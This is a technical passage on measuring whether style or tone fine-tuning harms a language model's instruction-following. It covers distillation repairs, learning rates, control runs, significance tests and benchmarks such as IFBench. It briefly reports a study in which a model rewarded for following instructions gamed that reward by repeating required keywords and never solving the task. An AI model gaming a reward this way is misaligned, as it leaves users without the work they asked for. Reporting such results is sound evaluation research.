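Chat data alone lowered the score, which is odd because the model was only learning to write what it would have written anyway. Thinking Machines tested this more directly by sampling Qwen3-32B's answers to the Tulu 3 prompts and using them unchanged for SFT. The IFEval score fell at any practical learning rate.

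In theory, training a model on its own answers should not change it, because the updates to its weights cancel out on average. But they do not cancel within a single batch. Suppose a model starts half of its answers with "Sure". In a batch of 64 answers, 36 (56%) might start with the word by chance, and training on that batch makes "Sure" slightly more likely. The model now differs slightly from the one that wrote the data, so the remaining answers no longer exactly reflect how it would respond.

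The data start out on-policy and become off-policy as the model changes. Thinking Machines suggests that the resulting errors build up over long answers. The company did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete because the later batches also come from the original model, so they should tend to pull the changed model back toward it.

Chen, Razin and colleagues at Princeton (2026) also found losses from self-written data. In *Retaining by Doing*, they trained small Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average drop on other tasks. In one condition, each model trained on its own answers after the researchers had removed the incorrect ones. Trained this way on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost an average of 34.6 points on the other tests, one of which measured instruction-following. It lost 28.9 points when a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the answers. For Qwen2.5 1.5B,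 the losses were 14.0 and 11.9 points, respectively.

These losses are probably larger than a careful developer would see, since the group trained its smallest models at a high learning rate of 0.0001. Removing the incorrect answers also gave the models something new to learn. Still, the results show that training on familiar text can do harm.

### On-policy distillation

Thinking Machines repaired its document-trained model with on-policy distillation, which uses the original model as a teacher and the changed model as a student. The student answers a prompt. The teacher then reads the answer and calculates, for each token, how likely it would have been to write that token at that point. Training makes a token less likely where the student gave it a much higher probability than the teacher did. The quantity to minimise is called the reverse KL divergence:

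reverse KL = average over the student's own answers of [log P(student writes the next token) − log P(teacher writes the next token)]

The result grows as the student writes things the teacher would not. Suppose the student starts an answer with "Aw", and it gave that word a probability of 60% while the teacher gave it 1%. The difference between the logarithms is about 4.1, a heavy penalty. If both models gave "Aw" 60%, the penalty would be zero.

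Ordinary SFT trains a model on good answers written by someone else, so the model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation gives it that practice by correcting it on answers it writes itself. The model keeps writing new answers as it changes, so the data do not go out of date, unlike in the experiment with Qwen3-32B.

The researchers again used Tulu 3 prompts, which were unrelated to the company's documents. IFEval rose from 79% to 83%, and the score on the documents rose from 36% to 41%. The distillation started from the mixed version, so it recovered four of the six lost points, and the table should not be read as showing a recovery from 45% to 83%. It is still unclear from this experiment whether distillation can reverse a large loss.

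In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried the same repair on larger losses. They started with Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 74.3 on IFEval, and used SFT to train it separately on three tasks. They then distilled from the original model on general prompts.

| New task | IFEval after SFT | IFEval after repair | Share of the loss recovered | New-task score before and after repair |
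|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 35.3 | 52.9 | 45% | 66.2, 66.0 |
| Use of software tools | 49.8 | 59.1 | 38% | 63.2, 63.1 |
| Medical questions | 56.6 | 67.6 | 62% | 35.5, 35.6 |

The new skills barely declined, but much of the lost instruction-following did not return. Shenfeld and colleagues were comparing the repair with their own method, and more distillation might have recovered more. Still, the two studies together suggest that developers should expect only a partial recovery.

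*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes two attempts to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model's instruction-following with different teachers. They showed that reducing the distillation loss does not by itself ensure any improvement, so a developer has to run IFEval again after the repair to check whether the score has risen.

Simpler methods, such as InstructReplay or a little SFT on the model's own earlier answers, may do as well in some cases.

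### Would the repair erase the new tone?

Distilling from the original model would probably weaken a new tone. Knowledge of the company's documents survived because general chat prompts rarely call for it, so distillation rarely penalised it, but a warm tone appears in almost every answer and would be penalised often. The original model would give a low probability to an opening such as "Aw, I love that you're growing basil!", so distillation would penalise those words most heavily.

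Thinking Machines mentions a particular conversational tone as something developers might want to train, but its experiment tested only knowledge of documents. No one seems to have published a test of whether a trained tone survives after distillation repairs the model's instruction-following.

The closest evidence comes from Shenfeld and colleagues' alternative to SFT. The teacher is a copy of the model with an example answer in its prompt, and the student learns to write equally well without the example. The teacher sometimes opened with phrases such as "Based on the text...", and the student picked these up even though its own prompt contained no text to refer to. Distillation therefore passes on phrasing as well as skills, so an original model used as a teacher would probably pass on its old style.

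The researchers suppressed the stray phrases by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training. The same method might protect a warm greeting, but it would not protect warmth in the rest of the answer. They also found that the student learned less from a teacher with frozen weights than from one that was slowly updated to follow the student's progress.

Another hint comes from *Objective Matters*, in which Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives with the same LoRA settings, learning rate and number of training tokens. The six included ordinary SFT, DPO, and one that added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics and then asked it questions designed to detect narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, the SFT and DPO versions gave more answers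 that matched these traits, while the version with the penalty showed no significant change.

If such a penalty prevents an unwanted change of persona, it may also hold back a wanted one. The evidence is indirect, because the study did not run IFEval or try to train a persona. It also relied on a kind of questionnaire, and Contreras found that models' self-descriptions did not predict their behaviour. Maiya and colleagues used a similar penalty and still produced strong characters, so a mild penalty for departing from the original model doesn't rule out a new voice. But their training objective also included terms that favoured the character, whereas repair by distillation only trains the model to match the original.

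A developer could try to avoid the problem by giving the teacher the new tone. For example, the original model could grade answers with a system prompt that asks for warmth, so that it no longer assigns warm wording a low probability. But the IFBench study found that a persona prompt can itself make a model less accurate at following instructions.

Another option is to use different teachers for different prompts. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the model that was excellent at following instructions but had become worse at mathematics and reasoning. This expert graded only the answers to instruction-following prompts, and a frozen copy of the main model graded everything else. The final model gained most of the expert's instruction-following ability and kept its other abilities.

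For style tuning, the original model could grade answers to prompts with explicit format instructions, and a frozen copy of the warm model could grade the rest. The warm tone might fade on the prompts the original model grades, and perhaps on others too, so anyone who tries this should rerun both the tone test and IFEval after the repair.

### The source of the data or the learning rate?

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning causes forgetting. Chen and colleagues attribute it mainly to off-policy data. They compared SFT on a larger model's answers with reinforcement learning, which uses on-policy data. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points and lowered its average on the other tests by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points and left the other tests almost unchanged.

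They also tested other possible reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but in most cases removing it had little effect. Training with a simpler learning algorithm caused about as little forgetting. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote a fresh set of answers at the start of each pass through the prompts. These results suggest that the difference comes from how fresh the training data is.

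To explain the result, the researchers simulated a model as a curve with two humps, one for old abilities and one for the new task. SFT stretched the new hump to cover the target, then took probability away from the old one. Reinforcement learning moved the new hump and left the old one largely unchanged. With only one hump, SFT instead caused slightly less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the explanation depends on real models resembling the two-hump case.

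This account fits the empathy training by Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning and found no clear loss on IFEval. But off-policy training can also cause little loss, as Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) show in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They repeated several of the earlier experiments with different learning rates and batch sizes. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 7B trained to use software tools.

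| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.2 | 73.3 |
| SFT, gentle | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.3 | 69.9 |
| SFT, aggressive | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.4 | 40.1 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues' on-policy method | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.4 | 69.1 |

The two SFT versions were trained on the same examples. The aggressive one gained about one more point in tool use, so a developer who looked only at tool use would have chosen it, even though it lost about 30 more points on IFEval.

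Joshi and colleagues also repeated the MMLU experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. SFT with aggressive settings again lowered the average score on the other tests, this time by 33 points. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model gained more on MMLU, and its average on the other tests rose by half a point. Off-policy data is therefore not enough on its own to cause severe forgetting.

In their experiments, IFEval fell even with the settings that gave the best total of new skill and average performance on nine older abilities. SFT lowered it by 7 to 23 points, depending on the task, and the on-policy method lowered it by 13 to 23. After SFT on science questions, the average of the nine abilities fell by only 1.4 points while IFEval fell by 9. A developer who wants to protect instruction-following should therefore choose settings by the IFEval score itself.

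These losses may be larger or smaller in ordinary use. Joshi and colleagues report instruction-level loose accuracy, and in the tool-use comparison they gave the models prompts without the usual chat markers. But the difference between the two SFT versions is too large to dismiss, since both were tested the same way.

Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others, so developers can't rely on either measure instead of testing whether the model still follows instructions.

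Other evidence mostly supports a lower learning rate. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), SFT on reasoning problems lowered loose IFEval accuracy from 73.9 to 54.4 at a learning rate of 0.00002, but only to 68.9 at 0.000005. The two rates gave nearly the same scores on a mathematics competition, 22.1 and 21.3. Prashant and colleagues' adaptive schedule also prevented most of the loss.

In at least one case, a lower learning rate reduced IFEval more. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without chat training, after fine-tuning on reasoning problems. Its IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 54.3 at a learning rate of 0.00005 and to 40.5 at 0.00001. The low-rate version had also learned less mathematics, and perhaps had stopped halfway between its old way of answering and a new one. Developers should therefore try several rates instead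 of assuming that the lowest is safest, and should compare versions that have picked up about the same amount of the new style.

### Why widely used pipelines seem to forget less

Many published models remain useful after several rounds of further training, which is hard to reconcile with losses of 30 or 40 points. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 such models with their earlier versions. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a round of training but incorrectly afterwards, correcting for lucky guesses.

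There was far less forgetting than earlier research had suggested. Instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat model, caused low to moderate forgetting, where "low" means under 10% of questions. Training chat models briefly on small sets of reasoning examples caused very little forgetting. This case most resembles style tuning, which also tends to use a small dataset and start from a finished chat model.

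However, Harmon and colleagues measured knowledge and reasoning, and did not use IFEval. Where they found heavy losses, the models' answers often failed to follow instructions. Some models specialised in programming answered a question about US presidents and then added code. Others gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. The models may still have had the knowledge, but they no longer presented it as asked.

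The breadth of the training data may partly explain why these pipelines differ from the worst experiments. Models trained on narrow data, such as code alone, forgot more, and those trained on a mixture of subjects seemed to forget less. A tone dataset can cover many subjects and still be narrow if every answer has the same chatty form and no prompt sets a word limit. Some developers try averaging the weights of the old and new models, which takes little compute, but this did not reliably help.

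*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, reports that SFT lowered general abilities, including instruction-following, by an average of 33.2 points. It proposes using the fine-tuned model as context for its parent, so that one query can draw on the fine-tuned model's new skill and the parent's general abilities. Forgetting is evidently avoidable, but a developer can't assume that a particular training run has avoided it.

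### The neutral-answer control

A style study therefore needs a second copy of the original model as a control. Both copies should be trained with the same prompts, number of steps, batch size, learning rate and LoRA settings. The only difference should be that the control is trained on neutral answers, which the original model wrote in its usual voice. The control is necessary because even training on self-written answers can lower the score, as the experiments with such answers show.

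In an invented example, a chat model scores 74% on IFEval at prompt level. A developer trains one copy on warm answers and another on neutral answers to the same questions.

| Version | IFEval | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | – |
| Warm answers | 68% | −6 points |
| Neutral answers | 70% | −4 points |

The control scored 70% and the warm model 68%, so the warm tone accounts for two of the six points lost, or about 11 prompts. The other four points were also lost when the tone stayed the same. Without the control, the developer would blame the tone for all six. The original model's score isn't needed to calculate the tone's effect.

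Most of the loss in this example comes from the training itself, so the developer should first try lowering the learning rate or adding some of the original model's answers to prompts with strict formats. Making the voice less warm could recover two points at most. If the control had kept its 74%, the style would probably be the main cause, and toning it down might be the better remedy.

The warm and neutral answers should come from the same model, or the comparison will mix the effect of tone with the effect of imitating another model. It is simplest to have the original model write both sets, using a system prompt to make one set warm. The pirate experiment used this design. If the warm answers come from a larger model, as in Çalık and Akkus' study, that model should write the neutral ones too. The two sets should also be about equally long, since answer length may affect the score.

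DPO needs a slightly different control because it trains on pairs of answers. The developer can collect two neutral answers to each question and randomly label one "chosen" and the other "rejected", so that the model gets the same kind of training with no consistent preference to learn.

Even with a good control, the comparison may overstate the effect of style. A model already assigns high probability to its own neutral answers, so training on them changes its weights less than training on answers in an unfamiliar voice. In the example, some of the two remaining points could therefore come from learning anything new. Training a third copy on neutral answers from a different model would help to check this. If its score also fell to 68%, the warm tone would have lowered the score no more than other unfamiliar text.

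## How large must a drop be to exceed noise?

If a reader has only the two IFEval scores on the full set of 541 prompts, a drop must be at least about five points to exceed noise. A developer who can compare the two models prompt by prompt can often detect a drop of three or four points. The two-point drop attributed to the warm tone in the invented example with a neutral-answer control could therefore easily be chance.

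### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. Another 541 prompts of the same kind would include a few more or a few fewer that a given model passes, so its score would change although the model had not. The standard error is the typical size of that change. For a test scored pass or fail, it is:

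standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of prompts passed and n is the number of prompts. At 75% on 541 prompts, the standard error is 1.9 points. The score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's pass rate over the whole pool of prompts about 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval for a score of 75% is ±3.6 points.

If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.9² + 1.9²), or 2.6 points, and its interval is ±5.2 points. The table gives both figures, in points, for other cases.

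| Prompts | Score | Interval for one score | Interval for the difference between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 541 | 75% | ±3.6 | ±5.2 |
| 541 | 95% | ±1.8 | ±2.6 |
| 200 | 80% | ±5.5 | ±7.8 |
| 120 | 75% | ±7.7 | ±11.0 |

The experiments that trained models on other models' answers used 200 IFEval prompts. Shi and colleagues used the first 120 prompts in the dataset rather than a random sample. The losses they found after ordinary fine-tuning, between 33 and 62 points, far exceed any of these intervals. The 2.6-point loss that remained with replay amounts to only about three prompts. It is an average over six cases, but all six used the same 120 prompts, so any luck in the choice of prompts affects all of them.

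These intervals assume that errors follow a bell curve, an assumption that works poorly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true pass rates. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software provides, or a Bayesian equivalent.

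For a score of 75% on 541 prompts, switching from the usual formula to the Wilson interval moves the endpoints by only about 0.2 points. The choice of formula matters more for single types of instruction. A subset of 120 prompts may contain only five instructions about which language to answer in. If a model follows all five, the usual formula gives 100% ± 0, even though five successes don't rule out failures. The Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%.

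### Counting the prompts that changed

Treating the two scores as independent discards information, because both models answered the same prompts. If the set happens to contain many hard prompts, both scores will be lower, and much of that effect cancels in the difference. A paired comparison takes this into account by comparing the two models' results on each prompt.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a paired test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every prompt that both models pass or both fail, and counts only the prompts "lost" (the original passed and the new model failed) and "gained" (the reverse). If the models are equally good, each changed prompt is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The test asks how surprising the observed split would be:

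z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained)

If the two models were equally good, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 about 5% of the time, which is the conventional cutoff for calling a result significant. The p-value is the chance that equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

Suppose a tuned model passes 16 fewer prompts than its parent, a drop of three points. If it fails 46 prompts that the parent passed and passes 30 that the parent failed, z is 1.8 and p is about 0.07. If those counts are 20 and 4, z is 3.3 and p is about 0.001. The drop in score is the same, but the first case is weak evidence of a loss and the second is strong evidence.

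Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of the test that looks only for losses. For the first case, it gives a p-value of about 0.04, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. A result that is significant under one version of the test but not another is borderline, and a developer should choose the version before seeing the data.

They also measured how many IFEval prompts change result for reasons unrelated to the model. Their baseline, Llama 3.1 8B, passed 405 prompts (74.9%).

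| Change from the baseline | Lost | Gained | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set-up, run again | 1 | 2 | 75.0% |
| One graphics processor instead of eight | 19 | 17 | 74.5% |
| An older type of processor | 17 | 17 | 74.9% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 50 | 29 | 71.0% |

The first three changes should make no difference in theory. But computers round results, and different hardware adds numbers in a different order, so the rounding can differ slightly. That can change one word of an answer, and then the words that follow it. Hardware alone can therefore change the results on 36 prompts, and the number of changed results is evidence of damage only if losses clearly outnumber gains.

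After its weights were compressed, the model passed 21 fewer prompts, a drop of 3.9 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the drop is 1.4 standard errors and could well be chance. A paired test on the same answers does detect the loss, with a z of 2.4 and a p-value of about 0.02.

Under the formula, a net loss is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 times the square root of the number of changed prompts. If 36 prompts changed, a net loss of 12 (2.2 points) is enough. If 100 changed, it takes 20 (3.7 points). In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, the new training method's gain of 12 prompts would be significant only if at most 37 had changed. The paper reports only totals from one run per method, so readers can't check how many prompts changed.

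### The published drops

Çalık and Akkus likewise published totals, so readers have to treat their scores as independent. The table applies that method to their three models.

| Model | Drop in points | Standard error | Drop ÷ standard error | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 to 14.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 9.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 to 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 | −2.2 to 8.2 |

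The tuned Llama and Mistral models almost certainly do worse on this kind of prompt than the models they were tuned from. Qwen's result is consistent with anything from a small gain to an eight-point loss.

The leaderboard's figure is not a simple share of 541 prompts, because it is apparently an average of two scores. Converting it to an approximate prompt-level score gives ratios of 3.5, 3.3 and 1.2, which do not change the conclusions.

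The independent method probably overestimates the noise here. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs on many tests and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one score. If that holds for IFEval, the ratios rise to 4.8 for Llama, 4.5 for Mistral and 1.6 for Qwen, whose drop is still too small to distinguish from noise.

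Llama's score dropped 6.1 points more than Qwen's, but that difference has a standard error of 3.8, again treating the scores as independent, so it might be noise too. Qwen may not have withstood the training any better, so its smaller drop may not need an explanation.

By the same arithmetic, the encouraging results from the RLVER empathy training are uncertain. The worst of its four tuned versions scored 1.8 points below the stock model. If these are prompt-level scores on the full test, the interval runs from a gain of about four points to a loss of about seven. The four versions together make a large loss less likely, but all are compared with the same measurement of the stock model, and testing more versions doesn't reduce the error in that measurement.

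### How small a loss IFEval can detect

A test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when a loss of a certain size is real. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed for 80% power at the usual 5% limit:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

Here d is the loss to detect, and v is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a question. For pass-or-fail results with a small overall difference, v is roughly the share of questions on which the models' results differ. In Miller's example, v is 1/9, or 11%, and detecting a loss of three points takes 969 questions. A v of 11% suits IFEval fairly well, since compressing Llama's weights changed 15% of the results and moving it to one processor changed 7%.

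Under the same assumption, IFEval's 541 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point loss, but only about a 55% chance of detecting a three-point one. Detecting the two-point effect in the warm-versus-neutral example with the same 80% chance would take about 2,200 prompts, four times as many as IFEval has. A developer who cares about effects that small would need to write more prompts of the same kind.

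### Variation between runs

Chat models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model gets a slightly different score each time. *Temperature* is the setting for how random the choice is. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, or four prompts, in IFEval scores across five runs at a temperature of 0.6. Scores on much smaller tests vary far more. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across repeated runs, with the largest on mathematics tests of 30 and 40 questions.

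The 0.7-point variation between repeated runs understates IFEval's margin of error, because the runs all use the same prompts and can't show how the score would change with different ones. For this reason, *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, warns against using such variation to judge whether two models differ. The 1.9-point standard error already includes the randomness of a single run, so there is no need to add the 0.7 points.

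Averaging several answers to each prompt makes a paired comparison more precise. Pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of prompts, and Wang found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from randomness in the answers. For IFEval, a standard deviation of 0.7 points per run gives the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of about 1.0 point. Averaging five runs of each model reduces that to 0.4.

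Even with five answers to each prompt, the sample is still 541 prompts, not 2,705. Kübler and colleagues point out that counting each answer separately can make a trivial difference look significant. They average each model's results on each prompt, then randomly swap the two models' averages within prompts many times and count how often the shuffled data show a drop at least as large as the observed one.

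Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the randomness with less compute. A model that passes a prompt 60% of the time may then always pass it, and one that passes 40% of the time may always fail. The uncertainty then comes from the choice of prompts instead of the answers, so averaging several answers per prompt no longer reduces it. The test also no longer measures the model at the temperature its users will get.

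Training is random too. Two runs with the same data and settings still differ in the order of the examples and, with LoRA, in the starting values of the added matrices. Measurements of how much this matters vary, and none of these three used IFEval:

- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different random seeds, the numbers that set these random choices. The spread between the trained models was roughly twice the usual error bar for the choice of questions.
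- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model. In the most extreme case, a harmfulness score came out anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82. Every set of copies was still more harmful than its original model, so the direction of the effect was reliable even where its size was not.
- *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) found a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points over three seeds on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

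Variation between training runs matters if a developer wants to know whether a warm tone makes models worse, because one run is only one sample. It is irrelevant to whether one finished model is worse than its parent. Suppose IFEval scores varied between training runs by about 3.8 points, twice the standard error of a single score. The drop in Çalık and Akkus' Llama would still be real for that model, but as evidence about the training recipe it would shrink from 3.3 standard errors to about two. Mistral showed a similar drop, so a single unlucky run is a poor explanation.

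The remedy is to train several warm copies and several neutral ones with different seeds and compare their average scores. This is practical for small models. Çalık and Akkus' Llama took two hours and 20 minutes to train on two A100 processors, so three copies would take seven hours.

### Faults that no interval covers

These calculations assume that the test ran properly. Missing chat markers, a tight limit on answer length or a new software version can shift every score in the same direction, and adding more prompts reduces the noise without correcting that shift.

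Kübler and colleagues found that a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 12.8% on IFEval, against 89.1% for the original. It failed 419 prompts that the original had passed and gained only 6, so chance can't plausibly explain the drop. But the drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the model in another program, which suggested a bug in the software that had run it. The unusually low baseline in the neuron-steering study may have a similar cause.

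Smaller shifts are harder to notice. Running the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B with a different program cost it five prompts, or 0.9 points.

### Choosing the worst result

A developer who runs six tests and judges by the worst result is more likely to get a false alarm than one who runs a single test. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the six needs a p-value of 0.008 or lower.

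The largest drops in Çalık and Akkus remain significant after this correction. If we treat the scores as independent, the p-values on IFEval are about 0.001 for Llama and 0.002 for Mistral, both below the threshold of 0.0028 for 18 comparisons (three models on six tests).

Combining all the tests into one comparison avoids the problem but may hide the loss. Kübler and colleagues used the leaderboard's six tests, where IFEval supplies 541 of 25,282 questions, or 2%, so a nine-point drop on IFEval would move the combined score by 0.2 points. They therefore also offer a statistical test for the largest single drop. It replaces each changed question with a coin toss, records the largest drop among the six, and repeats this many times to see how large that drop gets by luck. A developer who names IFEval as the main test in advance doesn't need to correct for the others.

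Checking each of IFEval's 25 instruction types separately produces about one false alarm on average, so a drop in one type is a reason to read the failed answers but doesn't yet establish a real decline.

Choosing a learning rate by its IFEval score makes the chosen version look better than it is. If ten versions are equally good and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A developer can avoid this by choosing the version on one half of the prompts and reporting its score on the other half, though using fewer prompts widens the confidence interval.

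IFEval's 834 instructions are spread over 541 prompts, so treating them as independent can understate the standard error. Instructions in the same prompt share one answer, and an answer that stops early may fail all of them. Miller's correction for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test, which had many questions about each passage. On IFEval the correction is modest, because more than half of the prompts have only one instruction. Even if instructions in the same prompt always passed or failed together, the standard error would rise by only 36%, from 1.3 points to 1.8 at 83% accuracy. The easiest solution is to make the paired comparison at the level of prompts.

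### "No significant drop" and "no drop"

A model may have lost some instruction-following ability even if its developer finds no significant drop. With 120 prompts, even a ten-point loss could fail to reach significance. Smaller tests are more likely to miss a real loss, so treating a non-significant result as a pass gives developers an incentive to use fewer prompts.

To show that a loss is acceptably small, a developer has to define the largest acceptable loss. Medical researchers set such a margin before they test whether a cheaper drug is nearly as good as the standard one. They accept the cheaper drug only if the whole confidence interval for its disadvantage lies within the margin.

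For a style-tuned model, the largest acceptable loss might be three points, or one more failed request in every 33. After Llama 3.1 8B was moved to a single processor, it failed 19 prompts it had passed before and passed 17 it had failed. That is a net loss of 0.4 points, with an interval from a gain of 1.8 to a loss of 2.5. The change passes because even a loss of 2.5 is within the three-point limit. If a tuned model lost 31 prompts and gained 29, the net loss would also be 0.4 points, but the interval would extend to a loss of 3.2. That drop would not be statistically significant, but the model would not pass, because its loss could be more than three points.

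This differs from ignoring any drop under, say, two points, which would treat a result from 100 questions like one from 10,000. Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of only 0.3 points in a version of Llama 3.3 70B by using more than 20,000 questions, so a real loss can be small enough to accept.

The margin should depend on how people will use the model. Software that needs valid JSON may tolerate almost no extra failures, while a five-point drop might be acceptable in a companion app if it comes with a voice users prefer. The developer also has to set the margin before seeing the scores, because it is easy to justify a 3.2-point loss afterwards.

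IFEval's 541 prompts are too few to show that a loss is under one point. Even if losses and gains balanced exactly, fewer than eight prompts would have to switch between pass and fail, and moving a model to different hardware switches more than that.

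## Which further tests show whether a drop is a real cost?

A drop in IFEval score that exceeds noise shows that the tuned model has changed, but the change hurts users only if it affects the requests they make. A second benchmark can help show whether it does, because sometimes the IFEval score is almost the only one that falls and sometimes many others fall too. A steady IFEval score needs the same check, since some models have kept theirs while becoming much worse at following other instructions or at getting facts right.

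### Two similar drops with different consequences

*VerIF* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to follow instructions, with both code and a language model checking its answers. It then repeated the training with only one of the two checkers. The Multi-IF score below is for the third request in a conversation, and CFBench grades answers to Chinese prompts against checklists.

| Checkers used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
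|---|---|---|---|
| Code and language model | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Language model only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

The two versions trained with only one checker had similar drops on IFEval, scoring eight and ten points below the version trained with both. On Multi-IF and CFBench, the version trained without code checks did nearly as well as the full version, while the one trained without the language-model checker scored eight and 13 points lower. These gaps come from different training recipes, not a new voice. Still, a developer who sees an eight-point drop on IFEval after style tuning can't tell from that score alone whether the model would also do much worse on the other tests.

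### IFBench and unfamiliar instructions

Many developers train their models on synthetic prompts that use IFEval's 25 instruction types, so a high score may reflect training on those types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models can follow types of instructions they were not trained on. It has 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or writing every third word in French. The researchers added these instructions to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and people checked that each instruction suited its request. The test has 300 prompts, and a program scores the answers under strict and loose rules like IFEval's.

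When IFBench came out in July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, while many much smaller models scored above 80% on IFEval. The strong models on Qwen's 2026 model card all scored above 50% on IFBench, but still well below their IFEval scores. Pyatkin and colleagues see the gap between the two tests as evidence of overfitting, but harder instructions in IFBench could also explain it.

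Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained a model on IFEval's instruction types but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test used 1 to 20. It scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the same range as the test. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on data built from 433 of IFEval's prompts and tested it on the other 108. Its score on those 108 rose from 71.2 to 90.7, but its IFBench score rose only from 26.5 to 32.0.

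If training on instructions like IFEval's can raise a model's IFEval score without much improving its ability to follow other kinds, style tuning might undo some of that gain without much harming its ability to follow others. A drop on IFEval with a steady score on IFBench would fit this explanation.

Small models, however, score too low on IFBench for an unchanged score to mean much. Li and colleagues measured 22.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, which leaves little room for a drop, although the model scored 80.6 on their IFEval prompts. With 300 prompts and scores near 25%, the 95% interval for the difference between two models is also about ±7 points if the scores are treated as independent.

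Training a model on more instructions like those in IFEval can raise a low score but make the model less useful. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for following such instructions. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its AlpacaEval 2 score for general answers fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one extreme case, a prompt asked for the price cut that would maximise a flower shop's profit and required certain keywords. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. With an added reward for general quality, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 86.1 on IFEval, still above its original IFEval score.

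In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) designed a test that scores the main task as well as instruction-following. The model drafts a document from an outline, and most instructions apply to a single section. For example, the history section of an article on the ice hockey world championships must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and cover the competition's origins. Code checks how often the word appears, and a language model judges the content. The judge's F1 score against human ratings is 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

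Goldstein and colleagues also found that models with similar averages can fail at different things. On instructions about code snippets, Kimi K3 scored 0.98, while three other leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.83. A tuned model could likewise match its parent's average but have lost a skill the product needs, so a developer should split the scores on a second benchmark by instruction type too.

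### Instructions that oppose a trained habit

A style is most likely to cause trouble when the user asks for its opposite. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, tests whether models can break habits they learned in training. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, fall into eight types. Some ask for code without comments or for deliberately wrong answers. The type most relevant to style asks for unusual formatting, such as advice on several points with no bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks.

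| Model | All English questions | Unusual formatting |
|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 75.7 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.2 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 49.2 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruct | 30.4 | 16.0 |

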